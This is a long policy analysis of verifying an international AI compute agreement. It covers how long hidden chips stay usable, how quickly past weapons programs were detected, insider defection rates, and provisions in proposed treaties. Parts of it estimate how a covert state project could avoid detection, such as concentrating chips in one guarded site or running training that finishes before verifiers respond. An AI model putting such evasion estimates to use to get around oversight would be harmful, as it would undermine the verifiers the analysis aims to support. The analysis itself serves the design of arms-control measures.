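Iraq's chemical weapons aged at very different rates. In 1998 UNSCOM tested mustard gas from a dozen old artillery shells and found it still 94 to 97% pure after seven years. Iraq's sarin deteriorated quickly, partly because Iraqi factories had made it impure. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the CIA had bought at least 400 old sarin rockets from an Iraqi seller in 2005 and 2006. The sarin in rockets recovered in 2004 was at most 4% pure, but samples from the purchased rockets were up to 13% pure, more than officials had expected after so long. American troops found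 roughly 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991, and some could still injure the soldiers who handled them.

Biological agents vary just as much in how long they last. UNMOVIC judged in 2003 that any botulinum toxin left over from Iraq's old program had probably lost most of its strength. Anthrax spores survive far longer. Britain tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and had to disinfect the soil in 1986 because it still contained living spores.

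### How quickly chips break

An AFP story on SpaceDaily cites a Meta study in which 9% of AI chips failed per year. The number probably comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 148 faulty chips and 72 memory faults, or about 9% a year. But Meta counted faults that interrupted training, some of which technicians can fix by restarting or repairing a machine.

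Permanent failures are probably rarer. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous analysis, estimates them at about 4% a year. One of its checks is a study of 608 H100s, eight of which had a particular permanent memory failure within 146 days, a rate of 3.3% a year. That rate is based on only eight failures and covers only one type of failure.

If 9% of the working chips failed each year, half would still work after about seven years. At 4%, it would take about 17 years to lose half. Tritium's half-life falls between these two estimates. Of 500,000 hidden chips, between 377,000 and 442,000 would still work after three years, and between 195,000 and 332,000 after ten. The ten-year figures are much less certain, because hardware tends to fail more often as it wears out and nobody has run H100s for that long.

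A hidden site without spare chips would have to take replacements from its own broken servers. If each server holds eight chips and 9% of chips fail per year, only about one server in ten would still have all eight working after three years. Technicians could pool the working chips to fill three-quarters of the servers. Fans, power supplies and cables fail too, but these are ordinary products that verifiers could hardly track.

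Some evidence suggests that chips can last much longer than three years. According to Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s. Nvidia began making those chips in 2020. Google says some of its own AI chips are still running at full load after eight years. Both companies benefit from assuming long lifespans, which spread the cost of chips over more years in their accounts. A server can also stay in service after someone has replaced chips in it.

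The shortest estimate is that heavily used data center chips last one to three years. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed Google employee whose identity it could not verify. The estimate is hard to reconcile with eight-year-old chips at Google, unless the employee meant how long chips are worth running.

### Why companies replace chips that still work

A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs were used to train frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. For five designs released since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that chips are useful for training large language models for a shorter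 period of 18 months to three years, but expected them to do lighter work for several more years.

These figures describe companies that compete with each other. A data center has a limited power supply, so its owner can earn more by using that power for chips that do more computing per watt. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told AFP that AI chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. That loss wouldn't matter to a government hiding chips from inspectors, because it has no plans to sell them.

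The cost of the extra electricity is unlikely to deter such a government either. Running 500,000 H100s would take about 500 megawatts, which at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $260 million a year. The chips would have cost $12.5 billion at the average price of roughly $25,000 that Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's figures, so a year's electricity is about 2% of what the government has already spent. Hiding the bigger power supply and extra cooling that inefficient chips need is a larger problem for a cheater.

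A freeze on new chips would also weaken the commercial reasons for replacing old ones. If nobody could buy a better chip, the owners of declared data centers would keep their old chips running too. Hidden chips would then fall behind only by breaking down, and declared chips would be breaking down at the same time.

### The hidden share of world compute

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. It is mainly a policy recommendation, but it allows for cheating by assuming a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the time. Only about half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, so a hidden project that did nothing else would have about 0.5% of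 research compute.

The 500,000 is plausible given that about a million chips may be untraceable today. The 200 million is also plausible, and perhaps low. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the scenario requires a tenfold increase in three years, or about 2.15-fold a year. Recent growth has been faster, with the world's stock tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with some signs of a slowdown that are not statistically significant.

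If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, and the hidden share after *t* years is 0.25% / 2.5^t. The stock totals include retired chips, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this makes little difference because the last two years of sales account for most of the stock. The last column of the table gives the result if 9% of the hidden chips fail each year and the agreement allows owners to replace failed chips at declared sites.

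| Years after the agreement starts | World stock grows 2.5-fold a year | World stock frozen, no failures | World stock frozen, 9% of hidden chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.016% | 0.25% | 0.19% |

If growth continues, the hidden project's share falls by a factor of almost 16 in three years, almost entirely because new chips are added elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in one quarter of 2026, four times the scenario's entire hidden stock.

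The growth column may be too optimistic by the third year. It implies more than 3 billion H100-equivalents, which at today's 1 kilowatt each would use almost as much electricity as the world now generates. Unless chips become much more efficient, growth will slow.

For running AI agents, however, the hidden share could shrink even faster than the table shows, because newer chips have improved more at this work than in raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for such work rose 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute rose 2.6-fold. At that rate, a 0.25% share would fall to 0.05% in one year and below 0.003% in three.

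But a compute threshold is an absolute limit, so a fall in the hidden chips' share of the world's compute, even to 0.016%, doesn't affect whether they can reach it and break the agreement. At 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP, the loosest proposed threshold, in about 58 days. After three years of losing 9% of the chips annually, the survivors would need 77 days.

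### What better algorithms do for an old stock

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 1/6 of that next year and 1/216 in three years. The next table applies this rate to the hidden chips, assuming that the hidden project gets every improvement.

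| Years after the agreement starts | Hidden H100-equivalents still working | Time to match an initial 10^27 FLOP run, same algorithms | Time with sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 58 days | 58 days |
| 1 | 455,000 | 64 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 414,000 | 70 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 377,000 | 77 days | 9 hours |

Breakdowns would cancel out progress at this rate only if 83% of the chips failed every year, and no estimate of failure rates comes close to that. Progress might well slow under a freeze, because companies need compute to test new ideas, and an agreement might restrict research too. But even with a twofold gain each year, after three years the surviving chips could do as much as 3 million H100-equivalents running the original algorithms.

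*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, gave further support for this in December 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithms have dominated recent growth in AI capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The scenario's hidden cluster could perform that many operations in six days. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of those models. But Kaplan also thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a small hidden project might use other people's algorithms well without being able to discover many of its own.

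How much the project gains therefore depends on which advances it can use. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, all AI research would be public, so a cheater could read about a new model design or training method. Other advances are harder to transfer, including huge collections of training exercises, software written for particular hardware and methods that only help at large scale. For example, an H100 has no built-in support for the 4-bit number format that Blackwell chips can use, so a method that relies on this format would help an old cluster less.

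Larsen and colleagues want governments to steer companies toward advances that spread less easily. They also prefer declared projects to progress by adding compute instead of improving algorithms, because published algorithms help a hidden project, which falls further behind as declared compute grows. This makes sense if a hidden project already exists, but it means the world keeps producing enormous numbers of new chips that verifiers have to track.

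An agreement could instead lower its threshold as algorithms improve. But then a stock of chips that was too small to matter when the agreement began could become a problem years later, even if no one had bought or moved any chips.

### When obsolescence protects an agreement

Newer chips protect best against the danger that a hidden project will overtake everybody else. A hidden project with 0.016% of the world's compute would be very unlikely to do so, even if it could read all the published research. Declared projects would have far more compute for experiments and could use their stronger models to defend against whatever the hidden one produced. This protection lasts only if the declared stock of chips keeps growing and no new chips reach the hidden site.

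Other people's faster chips give much less protection if the danger is a particular capability, such as finding ways into other countries' computer systems. A model that could do this in 2029 could still do it in 2032. Better defenses might make it less useful by then, but somebody would still have to build and install them.

The chips' lifespan matters even less once the hidden project has finished training a model, because the model is a file that doesn't decay. A 200-gigabyte model fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s. If 99% of the 500,000 chips failed, the remaining 5,000 could still run 625 copies. The model resembles a finished plutonium core in that its owner no longer needs the equipment that made it, but unlike the core, the model can be copied.

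The argument from obsolescence mostly fails under a freeze, because the hidden share stays at about 0.25%, or falls slowly if declared chips are replaced but hidden ones are not. If the agreement also required dismantling 90% of the declared chips, the hidden share would rise to 2.4%. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. The stricter the cap, the longer verifiers need to keep looking for chips that went missing before it began.

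An agreement would have to last a very long time for the hidden chips to wear out. If the scenario's hidden project started in 2029 and never got another chip, it would still have between 177,000 and 319,000 working H100-equivalents in 2040, assuming the constant failure rates above. Even 177,000 of them could perform 10^27 FLOP in less than six months.

Hidden chips will probably stay usable for many years, so verifiers have to keep looking for them, as they do for missing plutonium. Unlike plutonium, the chips will wear out within decades, and they will become less important sooner if the declared stock keeps growing. But an agreement that freezes the declared stock prevents that earlier decline, and better algorithms can increase what old chips can do much faster than breakdowns reduce it.

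## Estimating how soon cheating would be discovered

Hidden chips could stay useful for a decade or more, so the harm they do depends partly on how soon somebody finds them. Past weapons programs give a rough idea of how long discovery takes, though the estimate depends heavily on the dates one chooses.

### Delays in nine programs

The table dates suspicion from when a foreign government or inspectors first had specific grounds for it, and proof from when inspectors' findings, or the state's own admission or display, settled the main question. Several of the starting dates are approximate.

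| Program | Start | First outside suspicion | Public proof | Years to suspicion | Years to proof | Source that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, calutrons | 1981 | 1991 | 1991 | 10 | 10 | Insider, after a lost war |
| Iraq, biological weapons | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 | 10 | Purchase records |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | 1991 | 2003 | 6 | 18 | Exile group's announcement |
| Iran, Fordow plant | 2006 | By 2009 | 2009 | Under 3 | 3 | Foreign intelligence |
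| North Korea, undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 1993 | 3 | 4 | Sampling |
| North Korea, enrichment | 1998 | 2002 | 2010 | 4 | 12 | North Korea's own display |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 3 | 6 | Intelligence from inside the Khan network |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 1971 | 1979 | 1992 | 8 | 21 | Insiders |
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 | 1983 | 1989 | 2 | 8 | Satellite |

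Cheating was suspected after a median of four years and proven after a median of ten. Captured documents first exposed none of these programs, and they revealed Iraq's work on a bomb design only after inspectors had found the calutrons.

The delays depend on when the count starts. Iran began building the Natanz plant in 2001, two years before inspectors saw it, so most of Iran's 18-year delay was research and purchasing. Counting from the construction of Tarmiya in 1987 cuts Iraq's delay from ten years to four. Counting from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, cuts the Soviet delay from 21 years to 17. The radar's delay grows from eight years to ten if the count starts when the Soviet government approved the plan.

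Estimates of detection time depend just as much on whether the end date is when cheating was suspected or when it was proved. In the Soviet biological weapons case, 13 years passed between the two, and in Iran's case 12. Foreign governments often had a fair idea of what was going on long before they could convince skeptics.

### How good the stronger systems are

The evidence is uneven for Baker's contrast between the IAEA's older safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and the strongest systems, which had no known major failure.

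The evidence against the older safeguards is strong. Seven non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT pursued nuclear weapons while in the treaty, and four of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) built secret facilities that the older safeguards did not detect. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

There is much less evidence for the stronger systems, because few states have tested them. No state is known to have built or run a secret plant for making bomb material while applying the Additional Protocol, so the protocol has hardly been tested against the problem it was meant to solve. Even if three states had cheated under a stronger system and verifiers had caught all three, the system might not be reliable, because one that catches only 37% of cheats would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three.

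Iran is the main test of the protocol, and Baker counts it as a success because inspectors confirmed undeclared nuclear activities there. But Israel, rather than the IAEA, found the site at Turquzabad. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them it did so mainly because of intelligence tips. The fourth was Iraq, where it had special powers after the Gulf War.

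The main test case for the stronger US-Russian systems was a Russian missile that violated a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia about five years after development began, but roughly two years before it finished testing the missile. Baker tentatively concludes that the monitoring was adequate. That seems fair for a missile, but five years would be long enough for ten six-month training runs.

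All these figures leave out programs that nobody discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think few such programs existed. Countries that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Even so, two of the ten countries that acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, did not quickly announce it.

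The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model to break into foreign computers or speed up its own weapons research, and it would lose some of that advantage by telling anyone.

### Who talked, and how many people knew

Insiders helped expose cheating in more cases than the table shows. In Iraq, for example, a defector told inspectors where to find nuclear records, and Hussein Kamel's defection led to another half a million pages of documents.

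Their motives varied. Vladimir Pasechnik objected to the Soviet biological program itself. Ken Alibek later wrote that a tour of American sites in 1991 convinced him the United States had no such program. A supposed American program had been the main justification he had heard for the Soviet one. Kamel had fallen out with Saddam's son Uday. The clearer common factor was a chance to leave. Pasechnik was in Paris, Kamel could drive to Jordan, and Alibek left after the Soviet Union collapsed.

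Very few people took such a chance. The Soviet program employed up to 65,000 people, and 18 years passed between its expansion and Pasechnik's defection. If the program had been at full size throughout, its staff would have worked 1.17 million person-years before one senior scientist defected. Iraq's nuclear program employed about 27,000 people, so ten years at that size would be 270,000 person-years. Both totals are too high because the programs took time to grow.

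Most of the Soviet staff could not have revealed much because they did not know the program's real purpose. Nobody knows how many people in either program knew its purpose. If 1% did, the Soviet program had one such defection per 11,700 person-years of work by those who knew, and Iraq's had one per 2,700. The Iraqi engineer fled after a war, so even the higher rate may not apply in peacetime.

### The staff of a covert AI project

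*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier AI development. One project would need only a small fraction of them. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek credited about 200 people in its paper on V3, then one of the strongest openly available models.

Some of the research could take place in a single room. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the project would still need a large cluster for testing and training.

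The cluster would need other staff. If 9% of its 500,000 hidden chips failed each year, technicians would have to deal with more than 120 failures a day. Builders, electricians and guards would also know about the site. Most of these workers would not need to know what the chips were computing, and the operator could tell them it was an ordinary data center.

If 200 people understood the project's purpose and were as likely to expose the project as their Soviet and Iraqi counterparts, the chance of an insider exposing it would be about 2–7% a year. Involving fewer people should lower that chance, but only if each person is no more likely to talk. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists the objection that the risk of exposure also grows with the importance of what the project achieves.

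AI researchers may have a stronger reason to expose a secret project than most weapons scientists did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that people in such a project might fear what it could create. They could also bring better proof. Soviet defectors could hardly take equipment such as fermenters with them, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that anyone with unrestricted access to a model's files could easily copy them.

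Automating research could delay discovery. If AI systems do most of the research, a project might need only a few dozen people who know its purpose, and the government could choose them for loyalty. Intelligence agencies would then have fewer people to recruit, even though *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation.

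### The chance of staying hidden

Suppose a project has the same chance *p* of being exposed each year, from all sources together. Its chance of staying hidden for *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. In the historical cases, the median delay was ten years to proof and four years to suspicion. Half of such projects would still be hidden after ten years if *p* were about 7%, and after four years if *p* were about 16%.

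| Yearly chance of exposure | Ten-year weapons program stays hidden | Six-month training run stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 48% | 96% |
| 16% | 17% | 92% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 71% |
| 75% | About one in a million | 50% |

A verifier who would probably catch a ten-year weapons program could still miss most six-month training runs. To have a 90% chance of catching a run before it ends, the verifier would need a yearly exposure rate of 99%.

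The six months do not include the time needed to divert the chips and build the site. If preparation took another two years and the yearly risk of exposure stayed the same, the chance of finishing undetected would fall to 83% at a 7% yearly risk and to 65% at 16%. Verifiers would have most of their opportunities to detect the cheating before the training run began.

A constant *p* is a crude assumption. The risk of discovery is probably highest when a government is buying equipment and putting up buildings, and lower once the site is running. It can also jump when a country loses a war or its government collapses, as it did for Iraq and the Soviet Union. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) also argues that the odds of secretly building nuclear weapons were low for much of the post-Cold War period, but that the big improvements in detection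 came in bursts, usually after a crisis.

Some projects are also better hidden than others. Suppose half have a 30% chance of exposure each year and the other half only 2%, for an average of 16%. After ten years, 42% would still be hidden, compared with 17% if all of them had the average risk. Those still hidden would mostly be from the 2% group, so a long period without a discovery should not reassure a verifier very much. The historical exposure rates are probably too high, because they come only from exposed programs.

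### What researchers expect

In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win. Because this figure combines the two conditions, the chance of staying undetected could be higher. For example, if a project that stayed hidden had a 20% chance of advancing fast enough, a combined chance of 10% would imply a 50% chance of staying hidden.

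The group thinks other governments would very likely detect the scenario's hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. It is less sure of this than of its conclusion that no covert project would remain by 2040, which assumes better lie detectors and ways to check AI workloads without revealing secrets. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it still describes its uncertainty as substantial. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

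Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, summarizes the argument that even fairly slow detection would have a good chance of coming in time. Governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But such a project might develop a single dangerous capability in much less than a decade.

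MIRI's technical governance team is more confident that its proposed agreement would expose a large distributed training operation. The operation would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of small sites, and MIRI thinks nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. That seems plausible, but a government could avoid much of this risk by putting its chips in one guarded building. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, however, the same team expects AI research in general to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips and has no other easily visible input.

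Koopmanschap and Barten are the least confident of the three groups, since they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Combining several independent methods would improve the odds of detection, but how much depends on intelligence agencies' capabilities, which are hard to judge from public information. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so human sources and satellites become less useful at about the same sizes.

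These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different cases. MIRI considers a scattered network, the AI Futures Project considers a very large hidden stock, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites at most a fifth the size of that stock. None of them gives a yearly chance of exposure that a verifier could use in the formula with much confidence.

Insiders could expose a covert AI project as they exposed Biopreparat, and if the project needs a decade, they may well do so before it finishes. But past programs usually took years to discover, even those with thousands of staff, and a training run can finish in months.

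## Writing the lessons into a compute agreement

A compute agreement could contain rules against most of the evasions that worked in the past. Three recent proposals take different approaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, is a full draft treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification (security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence) but don't write treaty text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research.

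### How the proposals answer past failures

| Provision | MIRI draft | Baker and colleagues | Research catalog | Past failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, updated every 90 days | Companies declare the chips they own and what the chips computed | Organizations likely to do forbidden research declare themselves and keep records | False first declarations by North Korea and Iraq |
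| Chip tracking | From the factory to supervised destruction | Random checks from the factory to destruction | Left to other work | Resales in the Khan network; Iraq's secret destruction of weapons |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country, if the council agrees unanimously | A supplement to other methods | Search warrants, perhaps from an international judge | Undeclared sites and long delays in Iraq |
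| Whistleblowers | Asylum for informants and their families; no retaliation | Regular meetings between staff and verifiers | Cash rewards and asylum | Eighteen years without a major defector from the Soviet biological program |
| Refusal of access | Chips that verifiers can't check must be switched off; the council handles other cases | Can count as a violation in itself | Warrants could allow no refusal | Refusals by Iraq, Iran and North Korea |

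Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and owners may not destroy chips unsupervised. This rule would have prevented one of the worst disputes in Iraq. Owners must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The draft's timetable for finding existing chips is less consistent. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every large cluster. An appendix sets different targets: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10, above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The draft estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP, its limit, would take about 1 day on 10,000 H100s, 12 days on 1,000, 117 days on 100 and 731 days on 16. These estimates assume low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, about 2.5 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak. The smallest clusters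 in each group would therefore come under monitoring at about the time they could first finish a banned run. If governments took the full 120 days, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish ten banned runs before it was registered.

Secrecy inside Biopreparat left most of the staff knowing too little to report anything. Baker and colleagues make a promising proposal for addressing this problem in a compute agreement, which is to let employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations. A technician who noticed that a declaration left out a server hall could report the omission without knowing what the hall's chips were computing.

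The research catalog suggests also paying informants, citing an American program for reporting financial fraud that gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft leaves payments out because they might look like bribes to betray one's country. Neither meetings nor rewards would help much at a secret military site whose staff never meet a verifier.

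The MIRI draft also repeats some old weaknesses. It copies the 1972 ban on "deliberate" concealment, although START later dropped the word "deliberate". It would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated monitoring there. Governments would probably insist on this, but Iraq's presidential sites show how easily such an exception can keep inspectors from searching a site properly. The draft also encourages governments to share intelligence about hidden sites but does not require them to, so inspectors could go without tips, as they apparently did in Iraq in the 1980s.

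None of the three proposals has a dependable way to find a small hidden data center. The research catalog calls secret data centers the hardest problem, and Baker and colleagues use inspections only as a supplement, partly because inspectors first have to know where to go.

### What inspectors would see

The main disagreement arises because nearly all of these provisions let outsiders see something. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they won't reach an agreement.

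In early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

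Daley expects AI to sharpen the conflict, because improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Suppose a verifier uses AI to analyze power readings from a data center. Better analysis would help the verifier spot a banned run, but it would also reveal more of what the operator wants to keep secret. The inspected country may then restrict the data, which would leave the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which restarts the dispute.

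One reply is to design checks that reveal only whether the operator complied. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results, while the inspected country controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The operator's model, data and code go in, the verifier's tests run, and ideally only a yes or no comes out. A 200-gigabyte model contains 1.6 trillion bits, so a verifier could not copy it from a few thousand one-bit answers. The research catalog proposes something similar for software, with an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only findings about compliance.

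These checks have limits. A check that returns only "no" does not explain what went wrong, and Baker and colleagues accept that an investigation might need to reveal more. The equipment could also have security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protecting data and checking that hardware is genuine. The verifier would still learn where the declared data centers are, but that may be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

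Panda and McKeon raise a different objection, that good verification has to avoid worst-case thinking. Governments find this hard when the stakes are high, and fear of a Soviet first strike never stopped influencing American plans. In AI, the equivalent fears are that a superintelligence escapes control or that a rival crosses a decisive threshold first. A government that wants protection from every such outcome may find no agreement good enough.

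The MIRI researchers would reply that this worst case is the whole reason for the agreement. They believe nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so their draft covers even clusters of just over 16 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues consider only violations that use thousands of chips for months. Like the three and seven inspections of 1963, these limits partly reflect how much uncertainty each group will accept.

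Near-certainty is a reasonable goal if MIRI is right about the danger, but no known method can provide it for clusters of 100 chips, which could reach the draft's limit in about four months. Governments would do better to agree on how large a violation they must catch and how quickly. The case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows the risk of treating every gap in the evidence as proof of hidden weapons.

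### A right that nobody has used

Checks with a yes-or-no answer suit declared clusters. At a suspected secret site, inspectors have to go in and look around, so the conflict between access and secrecy is most severe there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. According to the research catalog, the host cannot refuse. No government has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

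Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that governments don't invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Governments may also hold back because they might have to reveal how they learned about the site, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The right to request an inspection may have deterred some violations even though no one has used it, but we can't tell from the lack of requests. The IAEA's experience was also discouraging, since North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT when the agency first requested a special inspection of undeclared sites.

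The MIRI draft could make requests even harder. Every challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The 2015 nuclear deal avoided this problem by letting five of eight members overrule Iran. The draft also lets the inspected country approve the inspectors. These concessions may be necessary to get both governments to sign, but the 24-hour rule would then bind every country except the United States and China, where it matters most.

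Andersson Sundén and his co-authors, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, propose a global network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, another group at the centre, reaches a compatible conclusion. It scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored highest, at 58.7, and the Biological Weapons Convention got 18.8. The paper recommends giving priority to deep access and automatic triggers, which help verification keep working in the political conditions most likely to produce cheating. The scores depend partly on the chosen weights, and they measure the rules as written, not how many violations the rules exposed.

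An automatic trigger would need a very low false-alarm rate. If the network checked 1,000 data centers in a country every week and one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, the trigger would cause 52 unnecessary inspections a year. To stay within the MIRI draft's limit of 20, the rate would have to be below one in 2,600. The network could also miss sites with their own generators. A trigger can start an inspection without anyone accusing the host, but the host can still refuse to let inspectors in.

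START suggests a simpler remedy. Its members carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years, as the MIRI draft notes, and requesting a routine inspection did not imply an accusation. A compute agreement could let each side inspect 20 places of its choice a year without giving reasons or seeking the council's approval. If satellites had flagged 1,000 ordinary buildings by mistake, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all at that rate, so they would still depend on intelligence to choose well.

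Inspectors would also need the expertise to understand what they found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Responding before the run is finished

Finding a violation only helps if someone acts on it. The table shows how long the response took in five cases. The last column shows how many 10^25 FLOP runs a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could have finished in that time, at 29 days each.

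| Case | Warning or finding | Response | Delay | Possible training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite photographs, July 1983 | Soviet promise to dismantle it, September 1989 | 6 years | About 75 |
| Khan network | American surveillance, by 2000 | Seizure of cargo from the BBC China, October 2003 | About 3 years | About 40 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | Russian promise to open military sites, September 1992 | 3 years | About 35 |
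| North Korean plutonium | IAEA finding of noncompliance, April 1993 | Agreed Framework, October 1994 | 18 months | About 20 |
| Iran | IAEA finding of noncompliance, June 2025 | Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months | About 15 |

Military action can be much faster. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the IAEA's finding. The MIRI draft allows a government, as a last resort, to take "protective actions" ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, which the council would review afterwards. It cites the 2025 strikes and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but acknowledges that a precedent shows only that a measure is politically possible. Both examples are discouraging for a verifier because they led to inspectors losing access.

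The draft's peaceful procedure is quick by diplomatic standards. A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. But by the draft's estimates, 10,000 H100s could complete four banned runs in those five days. The council has no deadline for its decision, and its active decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

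A training run can finish within months, or within days under the strictest threshold, so the parties have to settle several questions before anybody cheats, including when suspect chips must be switched off. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to unclear evidence: asking for an explanation, investigating a particular site, using more intrusive checks, temporarily switching chips off and imposing partial penalties. For a large cluster that could soon finish a run, the temporary shutdown should come near the start of the series. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, stopping 10,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million, and the agreement could compensate operators whom inspectors clear. Ordering a shutdown works only at known sites, because the operator of a secret one would not obey.

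The parties also need to decide what evidence is enough to act on. If they wait for proof of a banned run, they will usually be too late. An unregistered cluster or a long refusal of access should be enough. Daley recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. Some consequences could take effect without a vote. For example, chip makers could be required to stop deliveries to a country that refuses access until it lets inspectors in, though it could still use the chips it already has.

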